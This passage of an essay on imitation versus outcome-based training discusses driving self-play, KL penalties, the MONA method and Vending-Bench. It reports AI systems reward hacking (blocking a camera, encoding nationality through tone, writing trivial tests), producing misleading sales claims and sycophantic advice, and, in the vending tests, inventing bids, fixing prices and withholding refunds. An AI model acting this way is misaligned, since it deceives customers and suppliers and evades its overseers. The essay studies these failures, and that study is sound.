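RL alone covered only 71% of the recorded distance, and the combination covered 88%. Driving slowly makes collisions easier to avoid, and the reward included nothing for progress. When the researchers added a small reward for progress, the combined system drove considerably further with little loss of safety. The other road users in the simulator repeated their recorded movements whatever the test car did, so some failures were collisions that a real driver would have avoided by braking.

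By 2025, simulators were fast enough to train driving systems without any human recordings. The Apple study *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving system on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, about 9,500 years of driving. This took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported cost of under $5 per million kilometres, the whole run would have cost less than $8,000.

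The self-play system beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without training on any of their data. In a simulation where it controlled all the traffic and its settings favoured safety, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. These results show that a system can score very well in simulation without recordings of human driving. They are not a controlled test of self-play against imitation, because the systems it beat differed from it in much more than their training, and some were hand-designed.

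People still had a large influence on the result. The reward included terms for staying in lane, avoiding harsh acceleration and obeying red lights, and Cornelisse and colleagues count nine such terms that the developers had to tune individually. Training also weighted these rewards differently for each simulated driver, so some were cautious and a few drove against the traffic. The system learned to cope with unpredictable road users partly because its developers had put many of them in the simulation. It also drove in a fairly human-like way, scoring 0.62 on a measure of realism, higher than several systems trained to predict human driving.

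*SPACeR*, published later in 2025, identified divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It rewarded self-play agents for driving like a large model of human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues then measured how much human data such a system needs. Their reward was much simpler than Apple's, with one point for reaching a destination and minus one for a collision or leaving the road.

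One study compared three driving systems: a leading imitation system trained on 52 days of human driving, pure self-play, and self-play with a KL penalty for departing from a reference model trained on small samples of human driving. Both self-play systems had about 63 years of simulated experience. The researchers tested all three in 10,000 new scenarios among recorded human traffic.

| System | Collisions where it was at fault | Reached the destination without a collision or leaving the road | Realism score |
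|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 52 days of human driving | 1.6% | 65% | 0.755 |
| Self-play, no human driving | 2.1% | 97% | 0.680 |
| Self-play, 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% | 97% | 0.725 |

The imitation model drove most like a person and caused fewer collisions than the model trained by self-play alone. It reached its destination far less often, but the self-play systems were rewarded for reaching theirs, so that comparison favours them. Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut its collision rate by about two-thirds. The imitation model needed much more data to drive well, and when trained on the same half hour, it was at fault for a collision in 12.5% of scenarios.

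Pure self-play also had more serious accidents. About 50 of its 213 at-fault collisions (23.3%) changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the level at which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. A version with human data had roughly one such collision. Pure self-play drove much faster, averaging 38 time steps per trip against 64, because the reward was worth more the sooner it came. Human drivers usually want to arrive on time and don't treat each second saved as a gain.

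Nobody has shown that these results carry over to real roads. The recorded drivers in the test could not react. Agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against such recordings did even better on this test, with an at-fault rate of 0.2–0.3%, but collided more often when they met copies of themselves. A system can learn to drive well among recordings without driving equally well among people. In a separate set of 200 especially difficult scenarios, the self-play systems with human data were at fault in 2.1–2.8% of cases.

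A system can miss a lot when its training score leaves out human conventions, as an attempt to build on Apple's work shows. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained smaller systems on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put one on the road. The system they studied more closely scored 29 on one benchmark where Apple's scored 93. It was about a tenth of the size of Apple's and had practised for 57 simulated years instead of 9,500, so its failures are weak evidence about the best that self-play can do.

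However, some of the red-light violations reveal a loophole in the reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering an intersection and penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars learned to go around the line by driving in the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. The researchers could close this loophole by also penalising cars for driving through the intersection on red.

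Giving way to other cars was harder to fix. In 63 tests at intersections and roundabouts, two cars would have collided if neither had slowed down. They never collided, but in 59% of cases the car with priority gave way to the one that should have waited. Hiding the lines that mark who must give way changed the outcome only once. The cars had learned to avoid one another without learning the human rule, which a person in the other car would have expected them to follow. People give way properly every day, but the researchers had no general procedure for deciding whether a car had done it, so they couldn't simply reward it. They suggested adding human data instead.

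### Predicting people

Developers sometimes want a system that behaves like a person, mistakes included. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program designed to choose the move a human at a given skill level would play. Maia uses a network similar to AlphaZero's, but it learned from human games played on Lichess and does not search ahead. It matches human moves far better than earlier programs did, though it is much weaker than the strongest chess engines. The paper also extended its methods to predict when a player will make a mistake.

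A chess teacher could use such a program to see where a beginner is likely to go wrong, or to give the beginner a realistic opponent. An engine that always finds the best move would be much less useful for either purpose. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the original Maia with a unified model, and *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claimed a 25% improvement in prediction over Maia.

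Maia succeeds because it is trained for the same goal it is measured on, which is doing what a person would have done. The human-trained Go network also won by this measure, as did the driving imitator, which had the higher realism score. These advantages help imitation in the market only if customers will pay for systems that behave like people.

### What decides the result

Outcome training has done best where a program can calculate the score exactly and the system can practise many times in a simulator. A system with an exact score still needs many attempts to find out which actions raise it. Waymo's RL-only system had a good simulator but still drove badly because its reward left out much of what makes a good driver.

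Human data has helped where success depends on what other people will do, because copies of a system are poor substitutes for human drivers or allies in training. But it has mostly helped outcome-trained systems. In Diplomacy and driving, the strongest results came from systems that optimized a score while staying fairly close to human behaviour. Imitation alone came first mainly on tests of resemblance to people, though it also had a narrow lead in Waymo's ordinary driving segments.

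Years of recorded human work give an imitation-based developer less protection if rivals can learn to deal well with people from much less data. In the 2026 driving study, 30 minutes of human data was enough for a developer with a good simulator. The insurer's rivals would probably need far more, because insurance claims vary more than nine-second driving scenarios and nobody has a simulator of claimants as good as the ones for traffic.

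## Does the choice have to be one or the other?

Developers of leading language models use both kinds of training. After a model has learned to predict human text, they often train it on a smaller set of worked examples from experts. Then they use reinforcement learning, with rewards that come partly from people's ratings and partly from automatic checks such as software tests. Developers choose how much outcome training to add and how far to let it move the model away from human behaviour.

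The insurer could buy a mixture too. Suppose adding a little training on cost to the system that copies adjusters saved $1.80 a claim and left wrongful refusals almost as rare as before. By stopping there, the insurer would give up only 20 cents a claim, a disadvantage that would ruin few competitors. But if most of the saving came only with more wrongful refusals, each insurer would have a reason to train a little further than its rivals.

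### How much each kind of training contributes

In 2026, Byrnes argued that imitation still supplies most of what language models can do, though he accepts that RL makes them far more useful. In his hypothetical example, 322 doublings from imitation raise a model's chance of completing a task from practically zero to one in a thousand. About ten more doublings from RL then raise it to 90%. Customers would pay very little for a model that works once in a thousand attempts, so RL could account for nearly all of the model's commercial value.

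The philosopher Toby Ord made a related case in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). When a model learns to predict text, it can learn something from every token (a word or piece of a word). Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, so that is the most a model can learn from each token. Ord estimates that the figure falls to about 3 bits late in training, when the model already predicts well.

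In RL on a pass-or-fail task, a model may write thousands of tokens before it gets any feedback. If it passes with probability p, the result carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 bit when p is one half and 0.08 bits when p is 1%. An attempt at a hard mathematics problem might take 10,000 tokens, so the result gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than prediction. For long software tasks, where an attempt might take a million tokens, it gives millions of times less.

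Ord cautions that his figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn much less than the ceiling from text. Partial credit can raise the ceiling for RL. Information also varies in value, and knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. He suspects that RL's inefficiency shows up as a lack of breadth. Prediction taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, whereas RL mainly improves performance on the tasks that developers choose to train on. If he is right, outcome training would give a developer a large lead in the work it targets and a much smaller one elsewhere.

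Byrnes also points to the reasoning that models write out before they answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed that RL by itself does little to keep this reasoning readable, yet most models still write it in recognisably human prose. He takes this as a sign that RL hasn't changed them very much. This evidence seems weaker than the arithmetic, since a model could reason in new ways and still write out its steps in ordinary words, as mathematicians do.

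One of the two main objections to Byrnes's argument was that a small amount of information can matter more than a large amount. A model needs an enormous amount of information to know which pastry each bakery is famous for, but a short computer program can describe a method of learning. RL might therefore set a model's goals and general way of reasoning while conveying little information. Byrnes agreed that facts about pastries have nothing to do with goals, but he thought that imitation shapes goals too. A model that has only learned to predict text will continue "I'm cold" with something about putting on a coat, and it will act on that expectation once it can operate tools. He also worries that RL weakens whatever decency a model picked up from people, though he doesn't know how quickly.

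The other objection was that companies wouldn't use a fifth of their computing power on RL if it taught models so little. A sensible company would shift spending between the two kinds of training until an extra dollar bought the same improvement from either. Byrnes answered that RL makes a small change that customers value highly, and that the only other way to get this change is to copy a model that already has it. Other readers added that text prediction has diminishing returns, since ten times more computing power removes only about 11% of the remaining avoidable error. They also said that writing an automatic check for a problem takes much less human work than writing out the solution.

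The "fifth" in this exchange is a guess. Byrnes first wrote, from a vague memory, that the share might be over 50%, and changed it after a reader reported that an AI system had guessed 20%. A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for its Grok 4 model is better evidence, though it covers only one company. It suggested that xAI had used about as much computing for RL as for text prediction. A few months later, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that ratio but had not reached it.

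For the four-step argument, how much companies spend on outcome training is more informative than how many bits of information it supplies. They are spending heavily on it on top of imitation, so they evidently expect it to improve the results that they or their customers measure. Even if imitation supplied 99% of a model's knowledge, companies would still compete over the remaining 1%.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

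If RL only makes a model better at using what it learned from people, outcome training might stay fairly close to human methods. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that premise in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with probability p of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it within k attempts.

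This measure can reverse the ranking of two models. Imagine a base model (one that has not yet had RL) with a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set. After RL, it has a 90% chance on six problems in ten and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 2% of the problems and the RL-trained one solves 54%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 92% and the RL-trained one solves only 60%.

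Yue and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. The RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt success from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

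Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems, and for most of them the base model had reached at least one correct answer by valid steps. Guessing is also nearly impossible in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. They concluded that the RL-trained models' solutions were already among those the base models could produce. But they studied fairly small open models and the RL methods of early 2025, and they suggested that longer training or better exploration might change the result.

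Liu and colleagues claimed later in 2025 that RL does give a model new abilities. They trained a model with RL for much longer, using a method called ProRL, and reported that it solved some problems the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) write in *RL Grokking Recipe* that ProRL's clearest gains came on puzzles with shapes made of letters, where the base model was poor. Byrnes doubts that this shows a new ability. If a solution takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises the figure to 95% per step, the model will succeed 36% of the time without having learned any step it couldn't already take.

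Sun and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They adapted a 2010 computer game about sorting robots into a programming puzzle with a syntax they had invented, so no model could have seen solutions to it. A small language model failed every problem in one family of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. It learned nothing from pass-or-fail RL, because it never passed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, before returning to pass-or-fail rewards. For about 450 training steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Then its success rate rose sharply, and by the end it solved the whole family.

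The model had learned to do something it could barely do before. In a separate study, the researchers trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Those models did well on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations of skills, but poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) draws much the same conclusion from the later evidence. Long training, or training that moves from easy problems to hard ones, can take a model further, but it builds new strategies from skills the base model already has.

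Buyers may not care much who is right. A company that wants a working program could let a base model try 128 times and keep whichever version passes its tests, but it would pay for all 128 attempts. The insurer can't do that because it has no automatic test of a good decision and can't send a claimant 128 letters to see which works best. Most customers pay for the first answer, so RL can create a competitive gap simply by making good answers more frequent.

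The dispute matters more for what happens to claimants. Adjusters occasionally refuse valid claims because they rush or misread the file, so a system that copies them will sometimes do the same. Training that system to reduce costs could make this existing mistake common.

### Charging for distance from human behaviour

Developers can limit this kind of drift with the KL penalty that helped the Diplomacy and driving systems. Let π₀ be a reference model trained by imitation. Instead of maximising reward alone, training maximises

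E[r(x, a)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a | x) log [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)].

The sum runs over the possible actions. The penalty becomes very large if the system often does things that the reference model almost never does. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. The best policy under this rule gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a | x) exp(r(x, a)/β), so it starts from the imitator's probabilities and shifts them towards actions with higher reward.

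Suppose that the copied adjusters wrongly refuse 2% of a certain kind of valid claim, and that refusing earns more reward than paying. The system will refuse 3.3% of these claims if the extra reward is half of β, 13% if it is twice β, and 75% if it is five times β. A developer who sets β high keeps these refusals rare but also gives up useful departures, such as a clearer letter that no adjuster would have thought of writing. The penalty depends on how unusual an action is, so it discourages helpful novelties as much as equally unusual harmful ones.

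The developer chooses β, so competition can influence it directly. If a rival halves its β, an insurer will see the rival's cost per claim fall and can lower its own β in response. Some researchers have already removed the penalty. Yue and colleagues followed two other research teams in leaving it out when they compared RL methods, so that it wouldn't constrain learning. When they put a weak penalty back, first-attempt success hardly changed, but the model solved far fewer problems when given 128 attempts. A weak penalty may therefore do little harm to first-attempt success, but in this test it did not help preserve the base model's range.

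A strong penalty can also fail. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the reference model is only a prediction of what people do. Adjusters never answer a claimant with a blank letter, but a limited number of files can't establish that, so a model trained on them might give a blank letter a probability of one in 20,000. If blank letters happened to close files cheaply, the RL system could send one every time for a penalty of log 20,000, or about 10 units, called nats. By the same measure, the system would be infinitely far from the real adjusters, even though it was fairly close to the model of them.

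The paper's main theorem is that this problem gets worse in new situations. The proof considers an ideal predictor that weighs every possible explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones. One explanation is that people behave normally until a particular event occurs, and from then on do whatever maximises the reward. If the event has never occurred, past data can't count against this explanation. If it takes Δ more bits to write down than the ordinary explanation, the predictor must give it at least 2^(−Δ) times as much weight. An RL system can therefore wait for the event and switch to near-maximal reward for a one-off penalty of about Δ bits. That penalty doesn't depend on how well the people behaved or how long the system keeps running afterwards. More data helps only by using up the simple events that have not happened yet, which provably happens extraordinarily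 slowly.

Cohen and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a language model played a teacher talking to a student. The teacher received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral, an imitation-trained model, generated those replies and also served as the reference model. The experiment limited the teacher's total departure from the reference model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

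The teacher learned to say nothing, because a silent student counts as neutral, which earns half marks. Once both were silent, staying silent used almost none of the budget. A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the reference model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers responds to a student with repeated silence. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 10-nat one 85% of the time and over the 20-nat one 89% of the time. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations with the same budget, so a limit that looks strict per word can still allow a complete change of behaviour.

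Silence is much less serious than catastrophe, and the theorem concerns a predictor that nobody could build. The experiment supports one part of the reasoning, that RL can lead a system to adopt simple behaviour to which an imitator still gives some probability. It does not show that an insurer's system would do the same under a carefully chosen penalty.

The paper also proposes a repair, in which the reference model would consider every plausible account of what people do and give each action the lowest probability that any account gives it. The probabilities would then usually add up to less than one, and the remainder would be the probability that the system stops and asks a person. If people never do something, the system would almost certainly never do it. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a model efficiently. The paper also acknowledges two drawbacks that a buyer comparing costs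 would notice: the model might hold back superhuman performance, and someone would have to be available to answer questions.

### Judging the steps

A developer can also change what the reward depends on. Under process supervision, a person or model judges the steps of the work rather than the final result. For example, an adjuster could score each letter the insurer's system drafts on whether it was reasonable, without knowing what the claim eventually cost.

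Scoring each step isn't enough if the system still learns to raise its total score. It could first ask for a receipt that the claimant is unlikely to have, which looks like diligence, and later close the file for lack of documents, which looks like following the rules. Neither step is objectionable alone. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this a multi-step reward hack, a plan whose steps work together to score well in a way the designers would not want.

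MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary RL chooses the action at step i to maximise rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T, so an early action gets credit for all the rewards that follow. MONA maximises only the reward at step i plus an approval score for that step. The score is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happened afterwards. Under MONA, the request for the receipt would get credit only if the adjuster thought it would help settle the claim, and the eventual saving from closing the file wouldn't count.

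The Google DeepMind researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL, using the same step-by-step scores for both. In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary RL taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code could pass. This model earned a higher measured reward than the MONA-trained model, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

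In another, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary RL produced a system that never mentioned nationality but described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used the tone to decide. It scored above the maximum possible without using nationality, while the MONA system scored close to that maximum. In this deliberately extreme case, a lender that refused to discriminate would be right 70% of the time, and a rival that discriminated would be right nearly always.

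This is a very large competitive gap, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. They write that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary RL "almost by definition", since it does not try to maximise the total. It would probably never have found AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. But MONA can still do better than imitation, because an overseer can often recognise a good step without being able to think of it. They advise against using MONA for today's systems and recommend better monitoring instead. They intend it for much more capable systems, where people might not be able to detect reward hacking.

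MONA also can't stop a hack that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or refusing a valid claim in a letter that persuades a hurried reviewer. The approval must also stay independent of results. When the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and based approval on the outcome, the system went back to using nationality.

This last finding shows that competition would push developers toward basing approval on real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to set the approval score. At the cautious end, overseers approve only steps that would help them finish the job themselves. Further along, they consult a forecasting market or run a simulation, and at the far end they observe the real outcome, which is ordinary RL. Moving toward that end generally raises measured reward and lowers safety. A developer under competitive pressure could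 move one stage at a time and still call its method process supervision.

Good approval is also hard to automate. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a small simulated world in which a system should push one box into a hole but can get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original results, ordinary RL blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases. MONA with perfect approval never did, and it did the job properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned model of it. His best system also never blocked the camera, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. He attributes most of the failures to how briefly he trained it, so the gap might shrink with longer training. For now, the reliable version needs an overseer who is always right, and an insurer would have to pay skilled adjusters to approach that.

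### Copying the leader

A developer can also get the benefits of outcome training by imitating a system that has had it. This method, called distillation, uses the same −log π penalty, but the recorded actions come from another AI system instead of people. The copied model (the "teacher") has already made the millions of failed attempts, and the copy learns from every token of the teacher's successful answers. This avoids most of the waste Ord described.

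Yue and colleagues compared a small mathematics model with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. The imitation-trained version solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts they tested, whereas RL on the same small model helped only when attempts were few. In this comparison, imitation added new abilities, while RL mostly made existing ones more reliable. But the new abilities came from a much larger model, whose solutions RL had helped to produce.

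Copying narrows the gap between a leader and its followers, but a perfect copy performs only as well as its teacher. A copy can do slightly better if the teacher makes scattered mistakes that average out, as with the chess players, or if it learns from several teachers with different strengths. Going well beyond them requires trying actions that none of them takes and finding out which ones work, which is outcome training. If a rival copies the insurer's system in January and the insurer keeps training, the rival will be almost a year behind by December.

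A follower may be content with that, since it saves most of the cost of discovery. Leaders may even invest less in outcome training if others can copy the results quickly and cheaply. But copying doesn't help with goals that are hard to measure. Distillation reproduces the teacher's decisions whatever the reasons for them, so a copy of the cost-cutting system would refuse the same valid claims. Although the copy would be trained by imitation, the human adjusters would have very little influence on its behavior.

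## Do buyers choose by what is measured?

Developers can sell systems trained by imitation, by outcomes, or by any mix of the two, and buyers decide which ones spread. Step 3 of the argument is that buyers choose by measured results, as the insurer does with its cost per claim. Economic theory explains why buyers might neglect quality that matters, but also why many employers avoid rewarding only what they can count.

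### Quality that buyers cannot see

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed how good products can disappear from a market even though customers would willingly pay for them. His main example was used cars. The seller knows whether a car is sound but the buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which reflects their average quality. Owners of the best cars find that price too low and keep their cars. This lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale, so the price falls and more owners withdraw.

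The same thing could happen to insurance policies. Suppose a policy from a fair insurer, which pays all valid claims, is worth $500 a year to a customer and costs $480 to provide. A policy from an insurer that refuses some valid claims is worth $440 and costs $430. The fair policy creates more value, $20 rather than $10. But customers who can't tell the two apart, and who expect half of the insurers to be fair, will pay at most $470 for either. The fair insurer loses money at that price and leaves the market.

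Unlike the sellers in Akerlof's model, who know the quality of their goods, the insurer's managers may not know how fair their system is, because nobody gives them a count of wrongful refusals. Even an insurer with a very fair system would therefore have trouble advertising its fairness.

A used-car buyer can learn about the car's quality by driving it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) studied qualities that customers can't judge even after the purchase. Products with such qualities are called credence goods. One example in the paper was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased. An insurance decision is similar. A claimant whose policy excludes slow leaks usually doesn't know how long the pipe behind the wall had been dripping, and a second opinion from an independent adjuster may cost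 more than the claim is worth.

Much of what people buy from AI companies is easier to judge. If a program crashes, the buyer can tell that it is faulty, even if the crash comes a month later. Step 3 is most plausible for advice, decisions about other people, and anything else whose quality stays hidden after use.

The insurer has a second reason to ignore wrongful refusals, which is that claimants bear the harm. Using m for measured results and u for everything else, as before, let w be the share of the unmeasured difference that the buyer both notices and pays for. The buyer then chooses the outcome-optimized system when

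m_O − m_I > w(u_I − u_O).

In its strict form, step 3 sets w to zero. Suppose the outcome-optimized system saves the insurer $2 a claim and does $5 of unmeasured harm. The insurer will keep the system that imitates its adjusters only if w is above 0.4. If a thorough audit revealed every wrongful refusal, but lost customers and lawsuits cost the insurer only a tenth of the harm, w would be 0.1 and the insurer would still switch, because better information changes its choice only if it has to pay for enough of the harm revealed.

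### How fast a small advantage adds up

Step 4 says that purchases like this one add up. Imagine two groups of firms with equal sales, one using imitation-based systems and the other outcome-optimized ones. If the second group's sales grow by a factor of 1 + g relative to the first group's every quarter, its lead after n quarters is (1 + g)ⁿ. It therefore reaches a lead of R to one when

n = ln R / ln(1 + g).

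With a 5% advantage, the second group takes about 45 quarters, or just over 11 years, to become nine times as large as the first. With a 20% advantage, it takes about 12 quarters, or three years. With a 1% advantage, it takes 55 years, by which time both kinds of system would probably be obsolete.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the advantage persists. If a 5% advantage shrank by a tenth every quarter, perhaps because the imitation-based systems were improving too, the lead would never exceed about 1.6 to one. Even if the advantage started at 20% and shrank at the same rate, the lead would level off below seven to one.

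It also assumes that rivals never switch. They probably would, and switching can change market shares much faster than one group outgrowing the other. If a tenth of the remaining imitation users switched each quarter, and the two groups otherwise grew equally fast, imitation would fall from half the market to a tenth in about 15 quarters without any firm failing. Once nearly all the firms had switched, they would have little advantage over one another, and competition would push them to pass most of the savings on to customers.

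The insurer's $2 saving is too small to produce growth like this. If its premiums come to $500 million a year, saving $2 million lets it cut them by 0.4%. A price cut that small might win some customers once, but it is hard to see how it could make the insurer grow 5% faster every quarter for 11 years. To grow that much faster, the insurer would need a much larger gap, or a way of investing the savings that kept widening the gap.

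### What audiences reward

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train language models directly on the approval of customers, voters or readers. The study used two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales test, a model read a real product description and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers then chose between the pitches. Another language model played all the customers, with a different biography for each. The election and social-media tests worked the same way, with statements for real political candidates and posts about real news stories.

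The simpler of two methods trained the model to reproduce whichever message the majority preferred. It used the same penalty as imitation, −log π, but the audience's choices decided which examples the model copied. The second method also trained the model to predict what audience members thought of each message. The researchers then compared each trained model with its original version on new products, candidates and stories, and used a third model to check the messages for false or misleading content.

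These are the results for the second method, in which 50% would mean that training had made no difference to the audience's choices:

| Test and model | Contests won against the original model | Misleading or false messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
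| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. Another raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. The simulated customers saw the pitches but not the product descriptions, so they could not penalise an invented detail.

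The paper's abstract makes the link between higher sales and deception look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the first is a gain in win rate, measured in percentage points. The method that produced that gain increased misleading pitches by only 5.7%, which is less than the variation between repeated checks.

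Deception also seems to explain very little of the sales models' improvement. Llama's win rate rose by 5.9 points, while its share of misleading pitches rose by 0.3 points. Even if each of those extra pitches won only because it was misleading, deception would account for about a twentieth of the gain. The rest must have come from better writing or from exaggeration too vague for the checker to flag, such as a mention of "high-quality materials". By the same calculation, deception could explain up to two-fifths of the gain for Qwen's social-media posts. A seller could perhaps keep most of the extra sales if it checked for false claims and removed them.

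People responded much as the simulated customers did. Participants who compared pairs of product descriptions preferred those from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. However, they only said which product they would be more likely to buy and spent no money. The harmful effects also depended on how the audience was described. When the researchers used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but false election claims on average did not. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and may punish fabrications.

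Buyers who use a product themselves sometimes still prefer a version that may serve them badly. One example is sycophantic AI, which tells users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues studied its effects on people seeking advice about personal conflicts. In two of their studies, participants who used a sycophantic model rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return than those whose model didn't flatter them. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict.

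The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. That person isn't the customer and gives no rating. A company that trained on satisfaction or repeat visits would be rewarding sycophancy, even if nobody had asked for it. Still, an intention to return is weaker evidence than a renewed subscription, and not every quarrel ought to be patched up. The study measured what people like right after a conversation, so it doesn't show whether they would come to distrust a flatterer after a year of bad advice.

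### Shops run by AI

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model was very accommodating. Employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it lost money overall by selling below cost and handing out discounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*.

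Andon Labs, which helped set up the shop, also runs a simulation in which models operate a vending machine. A model starts with $500 and has one year to make as much money as it can. Its score is its final bank balance, according to *Vending-Bench 2*. Some of the simulated suppliers try to cheat the model. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete at the same location.

Models have improved quickly at running a vending machine business. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, against $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. It did so partly by avoiding refunds and coordinating prices with competitors. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the top score, $15,515. The results below combine balances from the single-player test with conduct Andon Labs reported from its tests. They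 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids; paid almost no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers |
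| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid $655 in refunds in the competitive version |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made up price histories; misled suppliers about agreed terms |

The two experiments show that being too accommodating can be expensive, but they can't separate the effect of training from the effect of newer models and simulated customers. The kind shopkeeper in Project Vend lost money while the ruthless ones made it, though it had been told to make money too. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which made generating profits its task and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The kind shopkeeper was also an older model dealing with real and mischievous customers. The later models were not products of pure outcome training, since all of them began by learning to predict human text.

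Comparisons among the 2026 models are more informative, but they only weakly support the idea that dishonesty increases profits. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception seen in its recent predecessors, though it sometimes fixed prices, and it earned much less than Opus 4.7. Most of the reasons were mistakes that a scrupulous human shopkeeper could avoid. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, accepted prices about twice as high, often left the machine mostly empty and charged too much for Coke.

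Misconduct didn't guarantee a good result either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote and was the only model to initiate price-fixing in five competitive runs. It still finished behind GPT-5.5 and the better-behaved Opus 4.8. In August, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six competitive runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and won. If the $655 also covers six runs, it comes to about $109 a run, or just over 1% of what GPT-5.6 Sol averaged when playing alone. Refusing refunds saved little compared with what a model could gain from better buying and pricing.

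Still, these tests reproduce the insurer's problem quite closely. The leaderboard ranks models by their bank balance and has no column for unpaid refunds or invented quotes. Andon Labs found the misconduct by examining what the models had written and done, which is the kind of audit the insurer doesn't perform. A buyer using only the leaderboard would choose GPT-6 Sol over GPT-5.6 Sol and would probably never hear about the unpaid suppliers.

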